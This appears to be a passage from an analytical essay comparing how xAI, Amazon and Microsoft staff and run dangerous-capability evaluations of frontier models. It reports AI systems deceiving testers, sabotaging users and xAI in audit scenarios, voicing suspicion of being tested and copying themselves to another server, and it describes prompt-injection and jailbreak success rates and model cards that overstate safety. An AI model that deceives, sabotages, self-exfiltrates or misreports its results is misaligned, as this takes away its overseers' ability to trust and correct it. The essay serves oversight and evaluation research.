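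xAI also dropped the draft's proposed tests of whether a model values power for its own sake and whether it resists changes to its values. Other promises became weaker. In February xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent catastrophe, but in August it wrote that it "may" do so if it decides this is warranted. The draft provided for an official called a risk owner for each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control. The final version still has risk owners but no longer lists the areas.

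Under the August framework, xAI would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a public honesty test, and answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The draft had given the first limit as an example, and the second was new. The framework also allows for cases in which the expected benefits of a release outweigh the risk that a particular test has identified.

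### One limit worked through

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions about whether a model lies under pressure. The tester first asks the question in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie. The tester then asks about the same matter in a neutral setting, to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. A question counts as a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them:

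dishonesty rate = questions with a consistent belief and a contradictory answer ÷ all questions

Under xAI's limit, a model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass.

| Model | Card dated | Dishonesty rate | Form of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | Original |
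| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Original |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | Original |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified by xAI |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | New grading by xAI |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | New grading by xAI |

Within a month of adopting the limit, xAI released a model that exceeded it. Grok 4 Fast is a cheaper model that can skip its reasoning step to answer more quickly, and in that mode it lied on 63% of the questions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding an instruction to be truthful would have lowered the rate to 54%, still above the limit. It also reports that the deployed prompt lacked this instruction, although earlier in the card xAI states that it did put the measure in place. The company advised developers who care about truthfulness to keep reasoning on, and rated the model's overall risk as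 low.

xAI could have argued that the limit applied only to the main mode, or that the benefits outweighed the risk. The card contains neither argument. It doesn't mention the limit at all. This is what the Future of Life Institute's complaint about non-binding thresholds means in practice: the measurement worked, the result was bad, and nothing visible followed from it.

Grok 4.1 Thinking passed by one percentage point. With 1,000 questions and a rate near one half, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so another set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit. A team that took the limit seriously would probably have tested more questions or explained why it accepted the margin.

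The second limit has a similar weakness. At the permitted rate of one answer in twenty, a user who kept rephrasing a restricted question would have a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts, if the attempts were independent. In November 2025 xAI published figures for the filter that screens such questions. It missed 3% of the restricted biology questions, which is within the limit, but 20% when testers added a prompt injection (text written to manipulate the system). For chemistry the figures were 0% and 12%. The framework doesn't specify whether attacks count towards the limit. The model behind the filter may refuse some of the questions that get through, so the true answer rate is probably lower, but xAI did not publish a combined figure.

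### Why such tests need few people

A company that uses a public benchmark avoids the expensive work of writing the questions and tasks. Virologists wrote the VCT questions, and academics assembled the hacking challenges in Cybench. xAI ran the challenges on Inspect, a free testing program from AISI. Multiple-choice answers can be marked without an expert, and another model can grade MASK and the refusal tests. An engineer with access to Grok could probably have set up most of the 2025 tests in a few weeks, and rerunning them on the next model would take much less time.

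A small staff isn't a fault if its tests measure the right things, but xAI's tests leave out much of what Meta's report tries to measure. WMDP tests whether a model can pick the right answer from a list, but an attacker needs help with a long series of practical steps. Meta paid for 44 tasks built around those steps. MASK measures lying in conversation, and AI Lab Watch objects that it "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The objection seems right, because Muse Spark copied itself to another server in Apollo Research's scenarios, and a question-and-answer test gives a model no opportunity to do that.

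xAI also left out elicitation. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Thinking, the Cybench score fell from 43% to 39% and the BioLP-bench score from 47% to 37%. The newer model may have been worse at these tasks, or the test setup may have suited it badly. xAI called the biology results "broadly similar" and did not pursue the question. When Meta faced a similar doubt, it ran a rival's model in Meta's own setup to find out.

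### The Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 cards

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, is six pages long, including the references. It covers refusals, honesty, sycophancy, persuasion, biology, chemistry and hacking. It has no test of whether the model could speed up AI research, although that ability matters for loss of control and the leading developers test for it. It also gives the model no overall risk level. The cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast had at least called the risk "low".

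xAI deserves some credit for using the card to correct an earlier error. Its refusal test consists of several thousand harmful requests in six languages, but staff discovered that the results in earlier cards came only from the English requests. On the full test, Grok 4.1 Thinking answered 7% of the requests. The card shows no sign that outside pressure prompted the correction. Still, the error had lasted through at least two model releases, and a second person checking the output would have had a good chance of noticing that five of the six languages were missing.

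xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, is only a little longer but contains the company's most ambitious work on loss of control. Staff adapted Petri 2.0, an automated auditing tool, to build detailed situations from handwritten scenarios and push the model towards bad behaviour. In the sabotage scenarios, Grok 4.20 acted against the user's interests 14% of the time and against xAI's 4% of the time. It voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 9% of all the audits, and xAI acknowledged that this did not rule out suspicion that the model left unvoiced. Outside evaluators, whom xAI does not name, looked for deception and scheming in an early version. This goes well beyond running a public benchmark, and at least one person at xAI must have known how to do it.

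The rest of the card looks hurried. On AgentDojo, a public test of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded 33% of the time, up from 5% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. On AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out malicious tasks, the failure rate rose from 14% to 30%. Yet xAI repeated, word for word, the earlier card's statement that safety training greatly improves the system's robustness. It also repeated that Grok does worse than humans on CloningScenarios, a test of genetic cloning problems, although its own table shows Grok 4.20 at 67% and the human baseline at 60%. Both statements make the model sound safer than its test results suggest. Meta's far longer report also has slips, but they don't affect its conclusions.

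xAI again published no AI research test. In place of a risk level it wrote that, with safeguards, the model did not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations.

### More tests and fewer limits

In December 2025 xAI rewrote its framework to comply with California's new law on frontier AI. It kept both numerical limits and made the risk owners responsible for periodic audits. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, drops both limits. It takes its structure and vocabulary from the EU's code of practice and is more thorough about process, with a full risk assessment at least once a year and a promise to release a model only if its risks are acceptable. xAI decides what is acceptable by reviewing "risk tiers", but the framework doesn't define the tiers or give a value for any threshold.

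The model cards grew longer at the same time. xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and SpaceXAI's 28-page *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed six days later. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) came out with its model on 12 August and is over 40 pages long, with about eleven on safety. Both cards include HackerBench, an in-house set of hacking tasks mixed with requests the model should refuse, and in-house collections of dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. For Grok 4.6, xAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model to check its cyber results.

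Both also partly fill the gap in AI research. xAI tested its models on 29 tasks from its engineers' work, such as finding out why a training run had gone wrong, and Grok 4.6 scored 61.1%. In another trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make itself run faster. It worked through 297 ideas and proposed seven changes, three of which xAI now uses in its public chat service. Meta treated such results as a possible danger and set a level for concern in advance, whereas xAI presents them as a selling point and doesn't say what score would concern it.

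Both cards leave out the sabotage audit from April and any test of manipulation, although the June framework lists harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks. xAI also regraded the MASK honesty test so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying, which is a reasonable correction. Grok 4.5's rate of lying under the new grading was 0.67%. But xAI did not publish regraded scores for the older models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from 49% came from a more honest model and how much from the new grading. The company now treats the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

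xAI reports that Grok 4.6 scores below its framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The June framework gives no such thresholds, and the two in the December version covered lying and answering restricted questions. The only thresholds xAI has published for such knowledge are examples in the February 2025 draft, which were 15% on VCT and 65% on WMDP's biology questions. Grok 4.6 exceeded both, scoring 67.4% and 90.0%. xAI may well have set higher thresholds internally, but it was supposed to set them out under promise II of the Seoul commitments, and nobody outside the company can check its claim without them.

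The longer cards also needed many corrections. In the first edition of the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0% on CyberGym because the model had refused to take part. The revised edition, published six days later, uses the developer's own figure of 78.1%, which leaves Grok only slightly ahead. The WMDP scores are identical in both editions, but the first describes them as results with safeguards on and the revision as results with safeguards off. The revision also changed two models' scores on a search test from about 85% each to 38.4% and 40.7%, figures apparently copied from a different test. For Grok 4.6, xAI corrected the results of four tests, including MASK, within five days. These quick corrections are welcome and show that someone rereads the cards, but it would be better to do so before publication.

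### Who does the work

None of these documents names a safety or evaluation team or gives the size of one. Meta's reports, by contrast, name two teams. xAI's frameworks mention risk owners without identifying any, and no version states who makes the final decision to release a model. The governance section of the June 2026 framework is one short paragraph. The Grok 4.20 card directs questions to xAI's website and press address.

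The Grok 4.6 card thanks 14 outside organisations for running tests or sharing results. Thirteen measured useful abilities such as coding, legal work or the design of machine parts. The card credits only Scale AI with a safety test, which checked refusals of radiological and nuclear questions. xAI does not name the firms that tested the model's hacking ability, so readers can't judge their skill or independence.

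The output still allows a rough estimate of the team's size. Two or three engineers could have produced the 2025 cards alongside other work, and the mistakes in them are the kind that very small groups make. The 2026 cards are harder to attribute to so few people, because someone had to write HackerBench, collect new jailbreaks, build the biology questions and prepare a version of the model for outside testers. That suggests a group of perhaps five to fifteen, though the number could be lower because automated tools now do much of the work of this kind.

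The growth is also harder to interpret because, by the time Grok 4.5 appeared, xAI had become part of SpaceX and had acquired Cursor, a coding start-up that helped train the model. Some of the new tests are as useful to people selling a coding tool as to people worried about catastrophe. One, for example, checks whether Grok claims to have done coding work it never did. xAI states that the main purpose of both cards is to describe what the models can do. The staff who produced the cards may be product engineers who also run safety tests. That would add real capacity, but it would not quite be the "substantial safety team" that the Future of Life Institute wants xAI to build.

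### The best defence of xAI

xAI has said little in its own defence. AI Lab Watch reported no response to its criticism. When Gizmodo asked about Grok 4.1, whose score for sycophancy had roughly tripled since Grok 4, it received an automatic reply. The case for the company therefore has to come from its documents, and it is better than the critics allow.

For most of a year xAI, unlike its rivals, had a limit that anyone could check. The Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable or quantitative. Outsiders can tell that xAI broke its own rule on MASK because it published both a numerical limit and its score, while a breach of a vaguer threshold would be harder to show. This defence of xAI became much weaker in June 2026, when the company dropped the numbers.

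xAI also took expert advice where it mattered most. SecureBio, RAND, the US standards agency NIST and the biology research group EBRC helped it to identify the steps at which someone making a biological or chemical weapon would need help, such as getting round controls on supplies. Its filters look for questions about those steps. Few other frameworks are as concrete about how an attack would unfold.

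This suggests a serious argument for a small team. Meta spent months establishing that Muse Spark might help with a biological attack, and then added safeguards. xAI saw Grok 4 beat human experts on public virology tests and added filters straight away. A company that assumes the worst and installs safeguards anyway can skip most of the measuring. This only works if the safeguards hold, so the effort saved has to go into attacking the filters. A filter that missed a fifth of restricted biology questions under a known type of attack needed more of that work. By August 2026 there were signs that xAI had done more of it. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of the requests in a standard set of jailbreaks and with 1% in longer, multi-turn attacks.

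The argument is weaker for hacking, where a filter can't easily separate attackers from defenders. In 2025 xAI relied on ordinary refusals because unnamed outside testers had found Grok less capable than a human professional. A year later Grok 4.6 scored 79.7% on CyberGym without safeguards, within four points of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in xAI's comparison. xAI now accepts in its framework that frontier models give attackers meaningful help. The model card also reports that Grok 4.6 complied with only 6.9% of harmful or borderline requests in HackerBench, but it assigns no level of cyber risk, and the framework has no numerical threshold for holding a model back.

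## The case that existing departments and outside evaluators can do the work, with Amazon and Microsoft as examples

Amazon and Microsoft had large security departments long before they signed the Seoul commitments. They also had staff working on responsible AI, a field that covers bias, privacy, harmful content and safety. On the third view, companies like these have no reason to build a separate team as Meta did, because they can give most of the testing to existing departments, hire outside evaluators for the rarest skills and keep a few people to coordinate the work.

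### The argument

The case starts with a shortage of experts. Few people know where an attempt to make a biological weapon would fail in practice, and some of the relevant knowledge, especially about nuclear weapons, is classified. A company can't hire a weapons designer to write test questions as easily as it hires a programmer, but a government institute can call on people with security clearance. A specialist firm can also make fuller use of an expert's time. Suppose a developer releases two major models a year and each takes six weeks of a virologist's time. An in-house virologist would have forty weeks left over, while a firm with four such clients could give one virologist 48 weeks of work.

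Outside evaluators may also be harder to pressure. An employee who finds a dangerous ability has to report it to colleagues who have spent months on the model and want to release it. An outside firm may lose a client by reporting one, but it has others. It can also compare results across developers. Irregular has tested models for both OpenAI and Meta, so it has a better idea of what a strong result looks like than either company could get from its own models.

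Existing departments could cover much of the rest. Security staff who break into their own company's systems to find weaknesses can judge whether a model would speed up that work, and threat analysts know what real attackers try. The Seoul commitments allow this, since they encourage external evaluations and don't require a dedicated team.

The weakest part of this case is the assumption that a good security department will produce good evaluations. A security engineer may know networks well but never have trained a language model, and may be unable to tell whether an attack failed because of the model's limits or because the test was poorly set up. Because existing staff know security, they can take on hacking tests more easily than biology tests. They probably have even less experience with models that deceive their testers, since ordinary security work gave them little reason to study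 such behavior.

### Amazon's framework

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, after METR had given feedback on it. The framework has one threshold for each of three risk areas:

- **Weapons:** the model could guide a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what public tools and research already allow.
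- **Hacking:** the model could enable someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
- **AI research:** the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

The last threshold is so high that a model could do nine tenths of a laboratory's research and still fall below it, although it might already have sped up research too much for the testers to keep up. Loss of control has no threshold of its own, so a model would not cross any threshold by deceiving its evaluators.

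Amazon tests models in two stages. A "maximal capability evaluation" finds the most a model can do. A "safeguards evaluation" then checks whether filters, refusals and other protections work. The order matters because a filter can hide an ability without removing it.

Amazon's framework mentions in-house red-teaming experts, red-teaming vendors, specialist firms and academics. It also describes the company's threat intelligence, trust and safety, and insider threat teams, which are learning to track attackers who target AI models. It gives no headcount and doesn't name the team that must report a crossed threshold. That report would go to a senior vice president, presumably now Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on foundational models, chips and quantum computing, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. DeSantis has an obvious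 interest in releasing models, but the chief security officer and the lawyers would get the report too. At Meta, by contrast, both officers who decide on the risk ratings work in the unit that builds the models.

### The tests of Nova Premier

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) presented Amazon's first results under the framework in July 2025. The seven researchers signed as Amazon Nova Responsible AI, the group that tests the company's Nova models. They compared Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, with its predecessor, Nova Pro.

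| Risk area | Test | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Four public question sets on biology, chemistry and lab protocols | Nova Responsible AI | Better than Nova Pro on all four |
| Weapons | 120 prompts on biology, with experts scoring the answers | Nemesys Insights (external) | Direct answers to 78 prompts; below the threshold |
| Hacking | Public knowledge questions and 40 security challenges | Nova Responsible AI | More knowledge than Nova Pro, no better at the challenges |
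| Hacking | Guided malware writing and a search for flaws in old versions of open-source code | Amazon's cybersecurity teams | Below the threshold |
| AI research | RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks | Nova Responsible AI, with a review by METR (external) | No competitive solutions in the tasks METR reviewed |
| AI research | 100 simulations with several copies of the model | Nova Responsible AI, with a review by METR | Flagged behaviour in 56; below the threshold |

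The most revealing test was by Nemesys, which chose 60 prompts on synthetic biology and 60 on microbiology and delivery systems, leaving out any question that appeared in WMDP. Three experts scored each answer blind. Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the rest directly, including 44 (61%) of the prompts that experts had marked as ones it should definitely refuse. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

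The safeguards performed badly in this test. The test was also an incomplete measure of capability, because it was not an uplift trial and nobody tried to use the answers. Krishna and colleagues called the analysis limited and promised more rigorous studies for later models, but they describe no change to the filters in response to the results.

Amazon's hacking tests did not separate its two evaluation stages. On one challenge, Nova Premier planned an attack on a Python program, but the content filters stopped it before it wrote the exploit. On several cryptographic puzzles, it described the right attack but didn't finish it. Krishna and colleagues thought this probably came from its safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". The same result can't be proof of both low ability and good safeguards. If Krishna and colleagues are right, the success rate understates what the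 model can do, and a maximal capability evaluation would need a helpful-only version. If the model simply lacked the skill, its failures aren't evidence that the safety training worked.

Amazon's own cybersecurity teams tried to use Nova Premier to write malware that security software would not detect. They also asked it to find serious flaws in open-source projects, using versions that still contained flaws the developers later fixed. This skilled work supports the claim that an existing security department can contribute. But these teams, too, credited the model's guardrails, and the report does not give the number of attempts or successes.

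METR read full transcripts for six RE-Bench tasks and rescored the submissions by hand. Every submission either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution. If Amazon made only one attempt at each task, six failures alone would be weak evidence, since a model with a 39% chance of success on each would still fail all six about one time in twenty. METR's confidence came from reading the model's work, where it saw no hidden ability behind refusals and judged that modest extra elicitation would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

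METR also reviewed logs from the simulations, which Amazon had built. In each round, an AI attacker invented a scenario and several copies of Nova Premier worked together or competed on a research goal, while other models scored their behaviour. The scorers flagged 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. With 100 rounds for each model, that difference is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Krishna and colleagues offer the charitable explanation that Nova Premier can handle more complex interactions. METR found no sabotage or strategic deception, but it noticed that Amazon's filters had been running during the trials and advised Amazon to repeat some of them with those safeguards off.

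### Nova 2.0 Lite

Nova 2 is a family of four models. In January 2026, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues published a second set of results, covering one of the four, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. They promised reports on the others as those models became generally available. As before, Nemesys reviewed weapons and METR reviewed AI research, but the paper named no outside reviewer for hacking.

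| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA (faulty lab protocols) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench (faulty lab protocols) | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| VCT (practical virology) | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Both newer models beat the human experts' average on VCT but scored far below Grok 4. The evaluators also built a test with pictures of 105 chemicals, some dangerous. To do well, a model had to recognise a substance from its structure and then decide whether to answer. Writing those questions required knowledge of chemistry, and Amazon credits subject matter experts but doesn't say who employs them.

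Nemesys ran a much larger study this time, with nearly 800 participants. It concluded that the model stayed below the weapons threshold overall, but found that the model's help improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for those topics. This is the clearest case in either report of an outside finding that led to a change, although Krishna and colleagues report no results from a repeat test with the new filters.

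They also leave out the size of the improvement and how Nemesys divided the participants. Those details matter even with 800 people. If Nemesys had split them evenly among the four kinds of weapon, and then between a group with the model and one without it, each group would have had about 100 people. The difference between two success rates near 50% would then have a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point improvement.

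To test hacking, the evaluators connected the model to Hack The Box, a commercial platform with realistic networks and private challenges whose solutions the model could not have seen. They first let it work alone, then gave it more context where it had failed, and finally had a person work alongside it. They found a marginal improvement over the human baseline in cloud security and judged that the model fell short of the threshold. This design was better than the tests on Nova Premier because it measured what the model added to a person's work.

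Krishna and colleagues still confuse inability with good behaviour in their write-up. In one challenge, the model gave the wrong number of bytes for a piece of storage and so never reached the answer. They write that it "avoided completing" the last step, as if it had chosen to stop. They also describe the hacking threshold in one place as help for a "non-expert", while the framework refers to a moderately skilled person. A model could help a moderately skilled person a lot but be useless to a novice, so the two versions could lead to different ratings.

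METR again based its view mainly on results that Amazon shared. This time Amazon also supplied information that helped METR rule out severe under-elicitation and set an upper bound on how long Amazon had used the model internally before releasing it. This information may have dealt with METR's earlier concern about the filters, but the report doesn't mention the repeat tests that METR had recommended.

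Amazon also buys other testing. *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds* (Dupuy, Battersby et al.) describes a continuing collaboration between Nova Responsible AI and the testing firm Chatterbox Labs to check safety while engineers are still building a model. The vendor Alice (2026) tested Nova Premier by hand in eight categories of responsible AI, including fairness, bias and privacy. Amazon's framework separates such categories from severe risks, so Alice's work provides little evidence about whether Amazon can test for weapons or large cyberattacks.

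### Ergo and the problem of open weights

In September 2026 an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that companies should release models when they are ready and safe, though Amazon did not call for an industry slowdown (*Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). On 1 December Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, an open-weight model that scored 74.2% on the coding test DeepSWE, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ergo is much weaker at very long tasks, scoring 20.5% on Amazon's internal test of them, against 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.2.

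Ergo's open weights remove much of the protection that Amazon relied on for Nova, because customers can run the model on their own hardware without Amazon's content filters and monitoring. Amazon promises in its framework to train models to resist malicious retraining, but someone has to test that resistance by trying to break it. The main evidence about the danger then comes from a maximal capability evaluation with the filters off, which METR had only recommended for some probes of Nova Premier.

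The Nova results can't replace such a test. Ergo also comes from a different group, Amazon Frontier Model Research, while Amazon's reports on severe risk have centred on Nova. Even its OECD submission, Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, focuses on how the company classifies risks in the Nova models. For existing departments to do the work, Nova Responsible AI or someone with the same skills has to serve the new group as well.

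Open weights let outside evaluators test the model without Amazon's permission, but only after the release, when Amazon can't take the weights back. For their work to influence the release decision, Amazon still has to give them the model beforehand.

### Microsoft's two-stage system

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) appeared in the same month as Amazon's and tracked three dangers: weapons, hacking and advanced autonomy. The current version (2026) adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, but sets no thresholds for those two because Microsoft is still researching how to test for them.

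Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks for six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. It runs them during and after the main training run, after further training and before release, and then at least every six months. It uses only benchmarks that are still hard, which usually means that the best models score below 70%. A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment.

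This suits a company that doesn't want to keep a large specialist team. Ordinary engineers can run the screening, and Microsoft needs biologists and expert hackers only for models that do well in it. But the screening could miss a model with unremarkable general abilities and one dangerous strength, perhaps because developers trained it on a lot of biological data. Microsoft intends to test for the dangerous abilities more directly as methods improve. The framework also gives no score that triggers the deeper assessment, so that decision depends largely on the judgement of whoever reads the results.

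The deeper assessment is much closer to a full dangerous-capability evaluation. Evaluators may retrain the model, connect it to tools or run several copies together to draw out its ability, and their effort should reflect the resources a real attacker would have. They must also write down their assumptions and any doubts about the method. The model then gets a rating for each danger. For weapons, for example, the rating is "high" if the model gives someone with a scientific or technical education meaningful help with a known threat. A model rated "high" or "critical" needs safeguards that bring the risk down to "medium" or "low". Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't find such safeguards.

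At this stage, Microsoft may give outside evaluators access to the model through an interface or ask them to review tests it has already run. Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve outsiders. This is a sensible safeguard against developers who would prefer to avoid outside evaluation, but it requires Microsoft to have such experts on staff. The framework does not name any outside evaluator or internal team.

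Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to attack the company's AI systems and find their weaknesses. The team is the natural candidate for the adversarial testing, and because it predates the Seoul commitments, it is a good example of an existing department that could take on new work. However, experience with attacks on products does not by itself provide expertise in biology or in models that resist human control.

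At Microsoft, the Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive a recommendation before they approve a model's release. The recommendation must include arguments that safeguards have reduced the risk to "medium" or "low", that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk and that the planned release is secure. The officers must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find the model's full abilities. People outside the team that built the model therefore make the decision, and Microsoft adds internal audits and board oversight. The framework does not specify how senior a delegate must be, which weakens the arrangement a little.

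For years Microsoft could also rely on OpenAI's testing, because products such as Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models. Microsoft's framework covers other developers' models if Microsoft substantially retrains them, which it defines as using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A lightly adapted OpenAI model would fall below the threshold, so Microsoft would rely mostly on OpenAI's evaluation for severe risks, though Microsoft's ordinary checks on AI products would still apply.

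That reliance makes sense as long as the original developer has evaluated the model and Microsoft hasn't changed it much. But Microsoft trains the MAI models itself, so it has to run or buy every step of their evaluation. Its framework describes a sound process for doing so, but unlike Amazon's two reports it contains no test results, so readers can't tell from it how much of the process Microsoft has the staff to carry out.

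### What outsiders cannot supply

A common objection is that outside work adds to in-house work but can't replace it. Amazon's reports support this. METR could see that the filters were on, but only Amazon could turn them off. METR could also ask whether Amazon had drawn out Nova 2.0 Lite's full ability, but it depended on Amazon for most of the evidence. After Nemesys found the radiological problem, Amazon staff had to improve the filters.

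Defenders can reply that none of this takes many people. An engineer can give an outside firm a version of the model without safeguards, and the firm can do much of the elicitation itself. Amazon's two reports have ten named authors between them, five of whom worked on both. The list omits the cybersecurity teams and may include people with other duties, so it isn't a headcount, but it suggests a small and fairly stable core that calls on other departments and outside firms.

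The objection shows that a company needs evaluators of its own, but a small core may be enough. It is less clear whether a small core can catch its own mistakes, and outside reviewers can help only in the areas a company invites them to examine. METR spotted the filter problem in the AI research tests. The hacking tests on Nova Premier had a similar problem, but no outside reviewer was named for them, and the report treated the filters' success as reassuring.

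OpenAI invited outside evaluators to test GPT-5.5 in more areas. Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, METR and the American and British government institutes all tested the model alongside OpenAI's own teams. Judging by their specialities, these groups include experts on deception, biology, hacking and autonomous work. Amazon named two outside reviewers for Nova 2.0 Lite. Meta also combined its own teams with many outside firms.

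This counts somewhat against the third view. If outside evaluation were a substitute for staff, the companies with the fewest evaluators should use it the most, but among these companies the pattern looks closer to the reverse. Three or four companies can't establish a rule, and GPT-5.5 deserved more scrutiny than Nova 2.0 Lite because it was more capable. Still, the best evaluators have limited time and good reason to spend it on the strongest models, so a company that plans to rely on them may find that they are already working with a developer such as OpenAI.

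### Payment, time and the right to publish

An evaluator paid by a developer has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Defenders of outside evaluation answer that employees depend on the company even more, and that accountants have long audited the firms that pay them. But accountants work to detailed auditing standards and may face legal penalties if they approve false accounts. AI evaluators have fewer rules to point to when a client wants a more favorable conclusion. Government institutes and nonprofits can avoid some of this pressure if their income doesn't depend on the developer, but they still need its cooperation to see a model before release.

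Access can limit an evaluation as much as money does. For Nova, METR mainly read results that Amazon had produced. That was reasonable while the model's attempts at research were failing in obvious ways, but it would be a poor way to assess a model close to the threshold, because reviewers who only read results can't try prompts or tools that Amazon didn't think of. Microsoft's framework allows for this by matching the form of outside involvement to the model's risk, though it sets no minimum period of access. A short deadline would be most harmful with a capable model, because evaluators may need many long runs to find out what it can do.

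In both reports, Amazon's own staff summarized the external reviewers' findings and wrote that the reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release. But the findings they describe are narrower. METR judged only the threshold for AI research, and Nemesys judged only weapons, with a serious reservation about Nova Premier's biological knowledge. Neither finding covers hacking, so together they are not a judgment on the release as a whole.

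Amazon presented METR's findings better the second time. In the Nova Premier report it paraphrased METR's conclusions, but for Nova 2.0 Lite it printed METR's own statement, including the admission that METR had relied mainly on Amazon's results. Amazon didn't give Nemesys the same space, and covered its study of nearly 800 people in a single paragraph. Amazon could let Nemesys publish the size of the groups and the average improvement in their scores without helping an attacker, though there are good reasons to keep the details of a radiological attack secret.

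## The case that developers behind the frontier need no such team

Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, most signatories can't divide the work among large departments, and their simplest defence is that they don't have to do it. The Seoul commitments apply to "frontier AI", general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose best model is a year behind OpenAI's has no frontier AI in this sense. It may owe the public a plan for when it catches up, but on this view it doesn't need a team of virologists now.

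There is a safety argument for the wording. If evaluators have found that a stronger model gives attackers nothing new, a weaker one very probably doesn't either. Testing the weaker model would also take scarce evaluators away from the strongest models.

Lawmakers and regulators make similar allowances, according to summaries by the Future of Life Institute. California puts its main duties on "large" frontier developers. Under the EU's code of practice, a company doesn't need independent external evaluators if someone has already shown that its model is about as safe as another, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort.

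### A line that moves

Being behind the frontier did not exempt signatories from their promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which applied to each company whatever models it had at the time. A company with no frontier models could have published a page to explain that and describe what it would do if that changed.

In another respect the exemption is too wide, because the frontier keeps moving. Suppose a company always stays *L* months behind the leaders. Under the Seoul definition it remains exempt, however dangerous its models become. If the exemption instead ended at a fixed level of capability, the company would lose it *L* months after the leaders reached that level.

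AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer six months behind the leader has a model that can complete tasks about two fifths as long. If the developer is still six months behind a year later, its newest model can complete tasks nearly six times as long as before, and the company is still exempt.

### A template with a fixed line

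METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an example draft for companies in this position, and it fixes the line in advance. METR describes such drafts as illustrative and does not recommend them as they stand. Under this one, a company treats its model as safe to develop and release, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, while three conditions hold:

- **General ability:** the model scores below a set limit on every test in a list, which might include general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The limits are below the best scores of early 2024.
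- **Dangerous skills:** the model scores well below human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- **Training data:** the company has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

The third condition guards against the weakness in Microsoft's screening, which could miss a model trained on a lot of biological data.

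A named person or team runs the tests, and the company publishes the scores with each release. It also forecasts when its models will reach the limits, based on how scores rise with training compute, and discusses the results with an outside auditor every three to six months. One or two engineers could probably do all this alongside other work. Companies already run many of the general tests to advertise their models.

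If a model fails any of the conditions, the full measures take effect immediately. The company must then look for strong evidence that the model, even with the best available tools and further training on harmful tasks, can't do the tasks a dangerous model would need to do. It repeats this for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it tested, and at least every six months. Before training a larger model, it needs a third party to approve a written argument that the next step is safe. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts frontier development.

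Two part-time engineers couldn't do that. The template postpones the need for an evaluation team, and the forecasts are supposed to give the company time to build or hire one. METR warns that even the full measures in the draft may not be adequate for developers of the most advanced models.

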